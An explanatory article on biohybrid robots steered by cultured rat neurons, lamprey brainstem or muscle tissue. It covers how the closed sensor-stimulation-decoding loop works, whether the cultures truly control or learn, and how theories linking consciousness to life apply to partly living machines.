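# Biohybrid robots controlled by living neurons, muscle or fungal tissue, and whether they are candidates for consciousness

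## What is a biohybrid robot, and why ask whether one could have experiences?

A biohybrid robot is a machine in which living cells or tissue do part of the sensing, control or movement. One of the earliest ran at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2002. The robot, a cylinder the size of a coffee mug, followed a chaotic-looking path around a circular pen about a metre across. The rat neurons that controlled it sat on a chip a few feet away. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002), a computer turned the neurons' signals into motor commands and the robot's sensor readings into electrical pulses for the neurons, and the whole loop took less than a tenth of a second. Steve Potter, the biomedical engineer who led the project, called the machine a hybrot, short for "hybrid robot", and said his group had taken cells in a dish and "given them back a body".

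If that description is even roughly right, the cells might also have got back some capacity for experience, since neurons in a working body go together with experience in at least some animals. Potter's group was studying how networks of neurons learn and whether computers could use the same methods. The question about experience comes mostly from philosophy and the science of consciousness, where one family of theories ties experience to being alive. Biohybrid robots are a difficult case for those theories because they are partly alive.

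### What the living tissue does

Living tissue can serve in such a machine as a controller, an actuator or a sensor. A controller supplies the signals that steer the machine, as the rat neurons did for the hybrot. An actuator produces movement. TechRadar's *One step closer to the Terminator?* reported that researchers at ETH Zurich grew muscle from mouse cells and used it to flex an artificial scaffold, which lets small robots swim and grasp. A sensor detects something in the surroundings. In *Ear-Bot*, Fishel, Amit and colleagues (2021) mounted the isolated ear of a desert locust on a wheeled robot that drove forward at one clap and backward at two.

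These labels can overstate what the living part does. The locust ear only turned sound into nerve signals, while a Python program counted the peaks in a sliding two-second window and chose the direction. More recently, the Australian company Cortical Labs used human neurons on a chip to help direct a four-legged robot toward a target, but Techno-Science's *A robot dog guided by living human neurons* notes that the device still relies heavily on conventional electronics, including a program that turns the cells' reactions into movement commands. So "neuron-controlled" can describe a robot steered mostly by neurons, or one steered mostly by software that receives a noisy signal from them. Living controllers don't have to contain neurons; some robots take their signals from mycelium, the network of threads that forms the main body of a fungus.

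Engineers have practical reasons for building robots with living material. In *Biohybrid robots*, a survey of roughly the previous ten years of work in the field, Webster-Wood and colleagues (2022) note that robotics still has problems with power consumption, damage and unpredictable terrain, and that living material is soft, heals itself and adapts. Heart muscle can contract millions of times without rest. Biologists can also test an idea about how tissue works by building a machine that should move if the idea is right.

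But living parts need looking after, and they die. The ETH Zurich robots can move only in a nutrient solution that feeds their muscle. Fishel and colleagues had to design a chip with circulating fluid to keep a locust ear working for at least a couple of hours. Neurons in a sealed dish last much longer, up to two years by Georgia Tech's account of Potter's cultures, but that was in an incubator, which is a large limitation for a robot.

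Usage of the term varies. Webster-Wood and colleagues include microparticles that bacteria push along, and *Yeast-Driven and Bioimpedance-Sensitive Biohybrid Soft Robots* (2025) has a separate category for robots that use DNA. The essay *Biological Robots* argues that new work challenges the traditional distinctions between machine, robot and organism. In the narrower sense, a biohybrid robot is an otherwise engineered machine with tissue as one component. This excludes whole animals under electronic control, such as the beetles in *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation* (2026). It also excludes organisms made only of cells, such as the tissue machines that Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues set out to design in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020).

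### Neurons in a dish

*An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes most of the biology behind a neural controller. The inside of a resting neuron is at about −75 millivolts relative to the fluid outside. This difference is called the membrane potential, and inputs from other cells raise or lower it. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires an all-or-nothing electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike, which lasts about a millisecond and travels along the cell's output fibre, the axon.

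An axon meets another cell at a synapse. When a spike arrives, the synapse releases a chemical that shifts the other cell's membrane potential, and that cell may then fire. The amount of chemical released per spike changes with the recent activity of both cells. Neuroscientists call this change synaptic plasticity and think that learning and memory depend on it, so an engineer might hope that a robot with neurons would improve with practice.

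Researchers typically make a dissociated culture by taking brain tissue from an embryonic or newborn rodent, separating the cells and growing them in a dish. Over the following days and weeks, the cells grow new fibres and form synapses with whichever cells are nearby. Chen and colleagues report that the culture's spikes, synapses and plasticity closely resemble those of a brain. Its layout is different because separating the cells destroys the original wiring.

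The main alternative is an organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue grown from stem cells that resembles part of an organ. Researchers usually start from human induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can become almost any tissue. A brain organoid has more kinds of cell and a richer internal organisation than a flat culture, but it is harder to feed, reproduce and record from. In *Wireless bioelectronic control architectures for muscle-powered biohybrid robotic systems*, Tetsuka and Hirano (2026) still list organoid control of muscle-driven robots as a prospect.

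### Closing the loop

A culture on its own has nothing to act on. A multi-electrode array (MEA) connects it to a robot through a grid of tiny electrodes on the floor of the dish, which can both record from the cells above and stimulate them. A negative pulse lowers the voltage of the fluid just outside a neuron. This raises the neuron's membrane potential, which is the voltage inside the cell minus the voltage outside, and if it rises past the threshold, the neuron fires. When recording, each electrode picks up the summed activity of the cells around it, so sixty electrodes under several thousand neurons (roughly the hybrot's proportions) give a coarse picture of the network's activity.

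The array makes possible a closed loop, in which the tissue's output changes the input it next receives. In a typical cycle, the robot's sensors detect something, such as a nearby wall. A computer uses an encoding rule to convert the reading into a pattern of stimulation, which the array delivers to the neurons. The computer then uses a decoding rule to convert the neurons' response into a motor command. The robot moves, which changes its distance from the wall and so changes the next reading. Chen and colleagues note that the two halves of the cycle can also run in parallel, which cuts the delay and is closer to how an animal's brain and body interact.

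People write both rules. A burst of spikes from the upper left of a dish means "turn left" only because a programmer decided it does, and a different programmer could have made the same burst mean "turn right". An animal's nerves control its muscles without a programmer deciding what each signal does.

### Muscle, nerve and light

These robots use two main kinds of muscle. Heart muscle cells beat by themselves, while skeletal muscle, the kind that moves limbs, normally contracts only when a nerve signals it to. A spike travels down a motor neuron to the neuromuscular junction, the synapse between the neuron and a muscle fibre, where it triggers the release of a chemical (acetylcholine, in vertebrates). The chemical sets off an electrical pulse in the fibre, which makes protein filaments inside slide past one another and shorten the fibre.

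An engineer can skip the nerve and stimulate muscle directly through electrodes. This is simple and reliable, but current spreads through the surrounding fluid, so it can be hard to make one piece of muscle contract without its neighbour. Optogenetics is more precise. Researchers give the cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash from a small lamp triggers only the cells it reaches. However, Tetsuka and Hirano explain that tissue and culture fluid absorb light and that lamps give off heat.

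Some recent robots also carry motor neurons that respond to light. A flash makes the neuron fire, and the neuron makes the muscle contract through a living junction. Living cells therefore carry out more of the steps between command and movement, though the command itself still comes from a lamp outside the tissue.

### Experience, intelligence and responsiveness

Definitions of experience usually start from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 formula that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, takes this as his baseline in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He adds that it probably feels like something to be a bat and probably does not feel like anything to be a stone. Any experience at all meets this standard, even a faint warmth with no thoughts about it and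 no emotion attached.

Intelligence, unlike consciousness, concerns what a system can do. Seth borrows a definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An ant that finds its way home across a desert has some intelligence, whether or not it has experiences. Seth allows that some forms of intelligence might need consciousness in practice, or the reverse. But an experiment in which cultured neurons get better at avoiding walls is primarily evidence about intelligence.

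Responsiveness requires less than either. The Ear-Bot is responsive because it reacts to claps, and a smoke alarm is responsive in the same sense. Some writers use "sentience" for the capacity to feel, and others use it for mere sensitivity to stimulation. Seth avoids the word for that reason, and he cites work by Brett Kagan and colleagues on neurons in a dish as one example of the weaker use. A headline about "sentient" brain cells may therefore refer only to responsiveness, though most people would take it as a claim about experience.

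### Living parts and a living whole

Biological naturalism, as Seth uses the term, is the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. If this view is right, a program on an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious, however intelligent it became.

The view is easiest to apply when the things being compared differ in many ways at once. A rat has cells, a metabolism, a body that repairs itself and a long evolutionary history, and a laptop has none of these. One can say that the rat is alive and the laptop is not, without saying which difference matters. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticizes this vagueness. He says it is not always clear what property animal biology has that computers lack, or why that property should matter.

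Biohybrid robots combine features of living things and conventional machines. The hybrot had living neurons that metabolized and fired spikes, but it also had a commercial robot body, a desktop computer and a pair of programmed translation rules. People assembled it from parts. Seth's argument is mainly about conventional AI on digital hardware, so any conclusion about a biohybrid robot has to be inferred from his view. That inference is difficult because the claim that only living systems are conscious can't be applied until one decides whether the system in question is a cell, the culture, or the robot with the culture attached.

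The problem becomes more specific when we consider homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions, such as temperature or energy, within workable limits. A rat does this when it shivers, and a single neuron does it by pumping ions across its membrane and repairing its own parts. In a biohybrid system, equipment outside the tissue does some of this work. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that use living neurons for computing, describes a typical set-up in which fluid-handling equipment brings nutrients to the culture and carries away its waste. The survey's term for this equipment, "microfluidic homeostatic system", is reasonable in engineering, but the equipment is not part of the living tissue.

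A robot may have living parts without being a living thing. A greenhouse is full of plants and holds its temperature steady, but nobody considers it a plant. A rat is also made of living cells, and biologists can keep many of those cells alive in a dish without the rat. In the animal, however, the cells and the whole body maintain each other, because the cells make up the organs the rat uses to eat, breathe and escape predators, and these activities keep the cells alive.

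Engineers have an ambition that sounds similar. *Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators* (2026) describes the field's ultimate goal as autonomous actuators that sense their surroundings, regulate their own activity and keep performing over long periods. However, a machine could meet that description while relying on a pump and a nutrient supply that a person refills. It would regulate its own performance without keeping itself alive, and that difference might matter a great deal in a life-based theory of consciousness.

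If living neurons in a suitable network are enough to make something a candidate for experience, then the hybrot was already one in 2002, and perhaps so was its dish of neurons with the robot disconnected. If a candidate has to keep itself alive, then the presence of neurons is little evidence that a robot qualifies, and we would have to find out what keeps each robot's cells alive and whether anything the robot does affects them.

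## How do neurons in a dish steer a robot?

The neurons' role is easiest to see in a robot that Novellino, D'Angelo and colleagues (2007) described in *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot*, because they reported nearly every setting. Their group at the University of Genoa built it around a Khepera, a commercial two-wheeled robot 7 centimetres across. It drove in a round arena 80 centimetres wide and was meant to avoid the wooden cylinders standing there. Its controller was a dissociated culture of cortical neurons from rat embryos, which had been growing on an array of 60 electrodes for 18 to 42 days.

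### Once round the loop

The cycle starts with eight infrared sensors on the robot, which measure how near the surrounding surfaces are. A computer combines the readings into one signal for the left side and one for the right, and an encoding rule turns each signal into electrical pulses at an electrode assigned to that side. Under the group's simplest rule, the computer sends no pulses until an obstacle is about 5 centimetres away and then sends one per second. Under another rule, the pulse rate rises as the robot gets closer, to a maximum of two per second on contact. A faster rate would convey the sensor signal in finer detail but could damage the culture. Conventional electronics do all the sensing and encoding, and the cells receive very little information, because the pulses vary only in location and rate and carry nothing about the obstacle's shape or size.

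Living tissue carries out only the next step, in which a pulse makes neurons near the electrode fire. Their spikes pass through synapses to other neurons, some of which sit over the electrodes the computer records from. A typical response has an early part in the first 50 milliseconds and a later part that can last until about 250 milliseconds. The robot receives a new command every 100 milliseconds, so the group needed pathways with a strong early response.

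A culture has no region for the left sensors or the right wheel, so the researchers had to look for usable pathways before each experiment. They sent 50 test pulses through each of at least five electrodes and counted the spikes that followed at the others. Ideally, pulses at a "left" input would raise firing only at a "left" output, and likewise on the right. In one culture that came close, electrode 15 recorded a strong response to pulses from electrode 16 and hardly any to pulses from electrode 48, while electrode 45 showed the reverse. In another culture, the same electrodes recorded responses no matter which site sent the pulses. The researchers discarded that culture because it would have given the robot much the same signal for an obstacle on either side.

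To detect the cells' response, the computer samples the voltage at each recording electrode 10,000 times a second and slides a 4-millisecond window along the recording. When the gap between the highest and lowest voltage in the window exceeds a threshold, typically seven times the standard deviation of the background noise, the program counts a spike. It ignores the first 4 milliseconds after each pulse, because the pulse leaves a large electrical trace that the program would otherwise count as neural activity.

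The program then smooths the spikes into a firing rate for each side and converts the rates into wheel speeds by subtraction:

left wheel speed = top speed − (scaling factor × firing rate on the right)

right wheel speed = top speed − (scaling factor × firing rate on the left)

An obstacle on the left therefore triggers pulses on the left, which increase firing on that side. This slows the right wheel, and the robot turns right, away from the obstacle. Each side has its own scaling factor, so that a culture with more background firing on one side doesn't send the robot round in circles. In one run, the left output produced 2,046 spikes and the right output 1,057, yet the wheels' average speeds were close, at 1.4 and 1.6 radians per second. The decoder also sharpens turns by running the slower wheel backward at a fixed speed.

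The robot's movement changes the next sensor readings, which closes the loop. The computer's share of the cycle takes less than a millisecond.

Some of the robot's movement comes from the program rather than the neurons. If the culture stops firing, both wheels run at top speed and the robot drives straight ahead. A constant in the program sets that speed, and neural activity can only slow the wheels. After a collision, the software reverses the robot for two seconds regardless of what the neurons are doing.

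### One set of spikes, several behaviours

How the robot moves depends heavily on the decoder. Suppose that in one time window the left group of electrodes records 12 spikes and the right group records 8. The decoder adds 0.5 centimetres per second to a wheel's speed for every spike on its side, so the left wheel runs at 12 × 0.5 = 6 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 8 × 0.5 = 4.

A two-wheeled robot's turning rate is the difference between its wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. Here that is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second, to the right because the left wheel is faster. The robot's centre moves at the average of the two speeds, 5 centimetres per second, so it follows a circle with a radius of 5 / 0.2 = 25 centimetres.

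Now keep the spikes and change only the program:

| Decoding rule | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spike adds 0.5 to the wheel on its own side | 6 | 4 | Curves right at 0.2 radians per second |
| Each spike adds 0.5 to the opposite wheel | 4 | 6 | Curves left at 0.2 radians per second |
| Both wheels start at 10, and each spike takes 0.5 from the opposite wheel | 6 | 4 | Curves right at 0.2 radians per second |
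| As in the row above, but the slower wheel runs backward at 2 | 6 | −2 | Turns sharply right at 0.8 radians per second |
| Each spike on either side adds 0.25 to both wheels | 5 | 5 | Drives straight |

The adding rule in the top row and the subtracting rule in the third row give the same movement here only because of the numbers chosen. If the neurons stop firing, the robot stands still under the adding rule but drives straight ahead at 10 centimetres per second under the subtracting rule. If the firing doubles to 24 and 16 spikes, the adding rule gives 12 and 8, a faster curve, while the subtracting rule gives 2 and −2, which makes the robot spin on the spot. The movement depends on the rule as well as the firing, so someone watching only the robot's path couldn't work out what the neurons had done.

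In 1984 the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors. Depending on the wiring, a vehicle with two light sensors can look frightened of a lamp or aggressive toward it, although only wires link its sensors to its motors. The Genoa robot is a Braitenberg vehicle with a culture in place of the wires. Martinoia and colleagues, also in Genoa, conceded in 2004 that any decoding strategy "is clearly arbitrary". Bentzen (2016) quotes this remark in *Black boxes on wheels*, a critique of the whole field.

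### Taking over an animal's circuit

In 2000, a group led by Sandro Mussa-Ivaldi at Northwestern University built the earliest of these robots by connecting a small wheeled machine to the brain of a sea lamprey, an eel-shaped jawless fish, rather than to cultured neurons. Science News' *Lamprey cyborg sees the light and responds* called the step unprecedented. Sanguineti (2000), in *Connecting Brains to Robots*, presented the robot as an artificial body for studying how neural tissue computes. Karniel, Kositsky and colleagues (2005) described later experiments in detail in *Computational analysis in vitro*.

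Karniel and colleagues removed the brain of a lamprey larva and kept it in cold, oxygenated salt solution. They placed two stimulating electrodes among nerve fibres that relay balance signals from the inner ear. Two recording electrodes picked up spikes from the brainstem neurons that receive those signals and send commands down the spinal cord. In a swimming lamprey, this circuit stabilizes the body's orientation.

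In the robot, the brainstem handled light. Brighter light on one side of the robot produced faster pulses on that side of the brainstem, and the computer averaged the resulting spikes over 300 milliseconds to set a wheel speed. Lamps stood around the edge of a workspace about 60 centimetres across. When one came on, the robot usually drove toward it for 5 to 10 seconds.

The robot drove toward the light partly because the researchers had arranged that it would. At the start of each experiment, they watched how it first responded to a lamp. If it approached, they left each recording electrode connected to the wheel on its own side. If it retreated, they swapped the connections, because a retreating robot soon lost the light and gave them very short paths to study. Saying that the lamprey's brain steered toward the light would therefore be misleading, since the brainstem supplied a consistent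 difference between left and right, and a person decided whether that difference produced approach or retreat.

The brainstem tissue did more than relay the signal, because its output depended on its own recent activity as well as its current input. Karniel and colleagues fitted mathematical models to data from 31 preparations and tested each model on wheel commands it had not been fitted to. Adding the circuit's activity from half a second earlier to a simple model that used only the current light signals cut the prediction error by about 25 percent. More complicated models that left out this earlier activity were still less accurate.

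With an intact circuit, engineers also don't have to search for pathways. Anatomists already knew where the lamprey's balance fibres run and which cells they reach, so the researchers could place their electrodes accordingly. They could also use the anatomy to test a model. The brainstem neurons they recorded from have no known direct connections across the midline, and a model without such connections predicted the data about as well as one that included them. Dissociated cultures don't allow a comparable check, because the connections differ from one culture to the next. Evolution had also shaped the lamprey's circuit for a task, even if the robot used it for a different one, whereas a regrown network has no task until a researcher assigns it one.

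### Robots with regrown networks

Bentzen credits DeMarse, Potter and others with the first use of a multi-electrode array to control a virtual robot, or animat, in 2001. Activity in rat cortical neurons moved the animat through a computer-generated world, and the computer sent back electrical stimulation that depended on its movements. The group gave the animat no particular task. Novellino and colleagues compare the work to neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of natural behaviour, because the researchers simply observed how feedback affected the animat's behaviour. Bentzen concludes that the group successfully read signals from a living network and used them for movement, but could not tell whether the patterns the animat traced had anything to do with how the neurons encode information.

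In *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter (2002) built the hybrot by connecting rat cortical cells on a 60-channel array to a Khepera II, the robot model that the Genoa group later used. The timing of the pulses sent to the cells depended on the robot's distance from eight infrared emitters around its pen. The decoder used the pattern of firing across the array and over time, whereas the Genoa decoder used two firing rates. This potentially preserves more of the network's activity, but makes it harder to say what any given pattern should mean. The published aims were less about driving the robot than about observing how feedback changed a culture over many months.

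In *Hybrots*, Potter, DeMarse and colleagues (2004) explained that they wanted a small network because a single layer of a few thousand neurons and glia (the cells that support neurons) is easy to photograph at high magnification and to treat with drugs. Both are harder to do inside a living brain.

MEART, a collaboration between scientists and artists, used a pneumatic drawing arm instead of wheels. A network of rat cortical neurons on a multi-electrode array controlled the arm, and the cells received electrical stimulation as feedback on what it did (Bakkum, Gamblen and colleagues, 2007, *MEART*). This was a closed loop, but no drawing could be judged wrong, so the project is weak evidence of how well neurons can steer. A successor called Silent Barrage, described in *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform*, linked a culture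 in Atlanta to 32 small robots that climbed up and down columns in a gallery on another continent. The columns were arranged like the electrodes, and the firing rate at two neighbouring electrodes set the height of each robot. This decoder displayed the culture's activity as a large moving map and didn't steer anything.

The Genoa researchers kept to obstacle avoidance, a task a robot can fail. *Modular Neuronal Assemblies Embodied in a Closed-Loop Environment* (Tessadori, Bisio and colleagues, 2012) describes their switch to neurons from the hippocampus of embryonic rats, kept alive on electrode arrays for three to eight weeks, and to a virtual robot in a circular arena with obstacles of different sizes. *Closed-loop Neuro-robotic Experiments to Test Computational Properties of Neuronal Networks* (Tessadori and Chiappalone, 2015) gives a protocol for such experiments. A researcher finds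 the ten most active electrodes, sends 30 pulses through each and chooses the two whose responses overlap least. The robot then takes a ten-minute test drive, and the researcher uses the responses during the drive to choose the recording electrodes again.

They also ran two control experiments that earlier work had mostly lacked. In one, the array had no cells on it. In the other, the cells received pulses at a constant rate, which carried no information about the obstacles. The robot navigated well only when living cells received pulses that depended on the sensors, and even then it hit obstacles several times in a 20-minute run. The group tried to reduce collisions by giving the culture a burst of rapid stimulation after each one, which raises the question of whether the neurons learned.

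The University of Reading robot, built by Kevin Warwick and colleagues, became widely known around 2010. Chen and colleagues describe it as a mobile robot called Miabot that had to avoid obstacles. The researchers searched the neuron culture for pairs of electrodes where a pulse at one reliably produced spikes at the other, and chose one pair to guide the robot. When the robot met an obstacle, the computer sent a pulse to the input electrode. If spikes followed at the output electrode, the robot turned away.

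### Bursts

All the robots with regrown networks had to work despite the bursts of spontaneous firing that occur in dissociated cultures. According to Tessadori and Chiappalone, the neurons begin to fire spontaneously after about a week, and their spikes start to cluster into bursts toward the end of the second week. In a mature culture, these bursts spread across the whole network at irregular intervals, so many neurons fire almost together.

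A burst can swamp the signal the robot needs. In the invented example above, suppose a burst adds 40 spikes to each side, bringing the counts to 52 and 48. Under the adding rule, the wheels run at 26 and 24 centimetres per second. The robot still turns at 0.2 radians per second but moves five times as fast, so the radius of its path grows from 25 centimetres to 125. A robot that was curving round an obstacle would lurch forward and might hit it.

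Slow smoothing makes this worse. The Genoa group's earlier decoder used a filter with a cutoff frequency of 0.1 hertz. In a simple filter with that cutoff, the effect of a burst takes about 1.6 seconds to fall to a third of its initial size, and by then the robot has received some sixteen new commands. Novellino and colleagues found that old bursts were outweighing the neurons' current activity. They raised the cutoff to 1 hertz, which cuts the decay time to about a sixth of a second but makes the wheel speeds more jittery. Tessadori and Chiappalone's software instead lets the researcher weight bursts and single spikes separately in the decoder, though the standard protocol sets the extra weight for bursts to zero.

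These measures change how the computer reads the bursts but don't reduce their number. Tessadori and Chiappalone cite the suggestion that cultures burst because they lack sensory input. The activity somewhat resembles recordings from sleeping animals. Wagenaar and colleagues used background electrical stimulation to replace some of the missing input, and this shifted cultures from network-wide bursts toward more scattered firing. Novellino and colleagues cite this work as an example of controlling the activity of a whole population of neurons.

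Too many pulses of background stimulation can fatigue a culture, after which it responds less. The computer also has to discard a few milliseconds of recording after each pulse. With 50 background pulses a second and 4 milliseconds discarded after each, the robot would lose a fifth of the neural signal.

### Did the Reading robot have a biological brain?

The Reading group called one of its papers *Controlling a mobile robot with a biological brain*, and Bentzen objects to both "brain" and "controlling". A brain is a three-dimensional organ with specialized parts, he argues, while the robot had a thin layer of cells with no known functional organization. He also says that such cultures contain only one type of cell, but Potter's contained glia as well as neurons. His objection about organization still seems right. The lamprey robot, ten years earlier, ran on part of an actual brain with its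 original connections, so "biological brain" describes it better than it describes the Reading robot.

"Controlling" is harder to settle because the word has several meanings. Bentzen starts with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. This doesn't help the Reading group, because nobody knows whether a culture wants anything. He then considers how movement researchers describe control in animals, where higher brain centres issue simple commands and lower networks turn them into coordinated muscle action, but a flat culture has no such division. Finally, he considers the engineering sense in which a thermostat controls a room. Even here, he concludes that the culture is unnecessary and that removing it would improve the robot.

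His best evidence is the Reading group's own account of its method. The researchers found "a reasonably repeatable pathway in the culture from stimulation to response" and used it to control the robot "as we saw fit". On this description, the culture produced spikes after a pulse, and people had decided in advance how the robot would respond to them. Conventional software could have made the robot turn at the same obstacles, probably more reliably.

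However, the cells in the Genoa experiment did help the robot navigate. It navigated worse with an empty array, when everything else was left in place. Bentzen is right that the cells are unnecessary if an engineer also replaces them. Their work was simple enough that a line of code connecting the sensors to the wheels could do it.

Bentzen would probably reply that this makes the culture a cause of the robot's movements, not their controller. He argues that if being part of the causal chain were enough for control, the robot's body would also control the culture, since its sensors cause the pulses. His objection to the word "controlling" seems fair, at least for a culture whose response to a pulse doesn't change over time. It would be weaker for a culture that changed its responses because of what happened to the robot.

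## Do the neurons learn, or does the computer do the work?

Tessadori and colleagues reported that their robot avoided obstacles better when the computer gave the culture a burst of rapid stimulation after each collision. The neurons may have learned from the collisions, the bursts may have made the whole culture more excitable for a while, or the culture may have drifted into a state that happened to suit the decoder. Any of these would have improved the robot's performance, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which one occurred.

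### What would show that the tissue had learned

*Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* defines learning loosely as a change in behaviour that brings growing success at a preset task in a fixed environment. For a neuron-controlled robot, the encoding and decoding rules have to count as part of that environment, because a program that adjusts the decoder during the experiment can improve the robot's performance while the tissue stays the same. The evidence also has to be a change over time, since a good score in the first minute may only mean that the researcher chose the electrodes well.

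Cultures also change when nobody is training them. *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010) reports seven experiments in which cultures received no stimulation for five hours. About a third of the functional connections changed significantly in strength. A functional connection is a statistical link in which a spike at one electrode predicts a spike at another shortly afterwards. Experimenters therefore have to compare trained cultures with cultures left alone.

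A stricter control is replay. The researcher records the pulses from a successful session and later delivers the same pulses regardless of what the culture does. If the culture improves as much, the pulses changed it but the feedback didn't matter. The change should also outlast the training, because an effect that ends with the last pulse could be a temporary change in excitability. It's hard to say how long it should last, since animals forget too.

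It is much easier to show that stimulation changes a culture than to show that it learns. Bakkum (2007), in *Dynamics of Embodied Dissociated Cortical Cultures*, switched between patterns of slow pulses every 40 minutes and measured how long spikes took to travel along axons. The travel times shifted by up to 4 milliseconds within minutes and 13 milliseconds within hours. The cells had adapted to the stimulation, but they had no task to get better at.

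### Stopping the pulses as a reward

Most later work builds on an experiment with rat neurons reported in *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (Shahaf and Marom, 2001). They chose a response in advance, which was firing at a particular place in the culture about 50 milliseconds after a pulse somewhere else. They sent a pulse every one to three seconds until the response appeared, stopped for five minutes and started again. Over repeated cycles, the pulses came to produce the response directly. The computer followed the same stopping rule throughout, so a trained decoder can't explain the result.

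A single success in this procedure is weak evidence of learning. In the version that le Feber and colleagues used, the chosen electrode responded to about one pulse in ten at the start, and the target was at least two responses to the last ten pulses. If responses were independent, a culture that never changed would reach the target in about 26 percent of blocks of ten pulses. A cycle could last ten minutes and include 120 to 200 pulses, so the culture would almost certainly succeed at some point by chance. The evidence for learning is a fall, from one cycle to the next, in the number of pulses needed to reach the target.

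Other researchers had found the result hard to reproduce, so le Feber and colleagues repeated the experiment. They tried the training 16 times and completed it in 10. Three cultures had no suitable electrode for measuring the response, and in three others the whole network's response to the pulses faded too quickly.

In five of the ten completed experiments, the number of pulses fell for about 14 cycles, rose again around the twentieth and eventually settled at a low level. In three others it was low almost from the start, which is hard to count as improvement, and in the remaining two it fluctuated without a clear trend. Averaged over all ten, the number of pulses fell as training went on, with a rank correlation of −0.33 between pulses and cycle number. Shahaf and Marom had published only the first 10 to 12 cycles, so their graphs would have ended before any rise around the twentieth.

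To find out whether the feedback mattered, le Feber and colleagues also measured how much each treatment changed the whole network. They multiplied the fraction of connections that changed by the average size of the change to get a "plasticity index", which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every connection changes by 100 percent.

| Treatment over about five hours | Experiments | Connections that changed significantly | Plasticity index |
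|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses that stop after the desired response | 10 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Pulses at randomly chosen electrodes | 4 | 35% | 0.20 |
| No pulses | 7 | 34% | 0.10 |

Pulses that depended on the culture's responses changed the culture about twice as much as random pulses did. The comparison isn't perfect, because there were only four random-pulse experiments and they didn't replay the pulses from a training session. They also switched between electrodes, whereas the training used a fixed one. But le Feber and colleagues found in separate one-hour experiments that this made little difference. They add that Shahaf and Marom's cultures showed no falling curve without feedback. These results make it likely that feedback mattered.

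However, the training changed many connections besides the selected one, strengthening some and weakening others, even in experiments where it failed. le Feber and colleagues suggest that a culture settles into a balance between its connections and its activity, and that stimulation pushes it into a new balance, which may or may not include the response the researcher wanted. If they're right, training can change a culture without reliably teaching it a particular response.

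### How ending stimulation could strengthen a connection

Marom explained the results with what he called the stimulus regulation principle, which holds that stimulation drives a network to keep changing its responses, and that when the stimulation stops, the network keeps the response it has just produced. The principle doesn't explain how the right connection gets stronger. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (2017) proposes a mechanism based on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the tendency of a synapse to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and to weaken when it fires just after.

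Take an input neuron that receives the pulses and an output neuron whose firing switches them off:

1. A pulse makes the input neuron fire. By chance, the output neuron fires a few milliseconds later, so the synapse from input to output strengthens.
2. The output neuron's spike ends the stimulation, so the input neuron doesn't fire again straight away. If it did, it would fire just after the output neuron, and the synapse would weaken.
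3. The strengthening therefore survives, and the next pulse is more likely to make the output neuron fire.
4. The reverse happens to a neuron whose firing tends to come just before stimulation begins. The input neuron fires after it, so the synapse from the input neuron to that cell weakens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulses arrive every 20 milliseconds, and that a synapse gains one unit of strength when its input neuron fires before its output neuron and loses one when it fires after. The input neuron fires at 0 milliseconds and the output neuron at 10. If the pulses then stop, the synapse keeps the unit it gained. If they continue, the input neuron fires again at 20 milliseconds, 10 milliseconds after the output neuron, and the synapse loses that unit. The network needs no separate reward signal and no representation of the task. "Avoidance" describes the result and doesn't imply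 that the neurons find the pulses unpleasant.

The mechanism is harder to apply to the original experiment. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity acts over tens of milliseconds, but Shahaf and Marom's pulses came at least a second apart, so the next pulse would arrive too late to undo the strengthening. Something slower must have been involved, and le Feber and colleagues suspect the network-wide bursts that pulses often set off, since these can last hundreds of milliseconds and involve many more cells than the pulse itself.

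### Inputs the network can't control

In some experiments, nothing the culture does can stop the stimulation. Masumori and colleagues studied this situation in *Neural Autopoiesis* (*Artificial Life*, 2020), using simulated networks and cultured neurons connected to a simple robot body. When a network could not learn an action that ended the stimulation, it gradually fired fewer spikes in response, while inputs it could control kept their influence.

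The same timing rule can produce this effect. If pulses continue whatever the network does, the input neuron will fire just after other neurons about as often as just before them. If firing just after weakens a synapse more than firing just before strengthens it, the input neuron's outgoing synapses will weaken overall. Masumori and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulated networks with an asymmetric rule like this.

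Fatigue could also explain why the living cultures respond less to uncontrollable pulses, since le Feber and colleagues sometimes saw responses decline even at one pulse every three seconds. The decline is therefore informative only if controllable pulses, delivered about as often, don't cause the same decline.

"Autopoiesis" normally means that a system continually makes its own parts and boundary. Masumori and colleagues use "neural autopoiesis" more narrowly. They treat inputs that a network can control as part of its "self" and inputs it can't control as "nonself", so a network that stops responding to some inputs has, in their terms, redrawn its own boundary. This boundary is a pattern of influence between neurons. The network doesn't build a membrane or repair its cells by ignoring an electrode, and a simulated network that produces nothing physical shows the same effect. Each cultured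 neuron does maintain itself biologically, but it would do so without the robot.

### When the computer learns too

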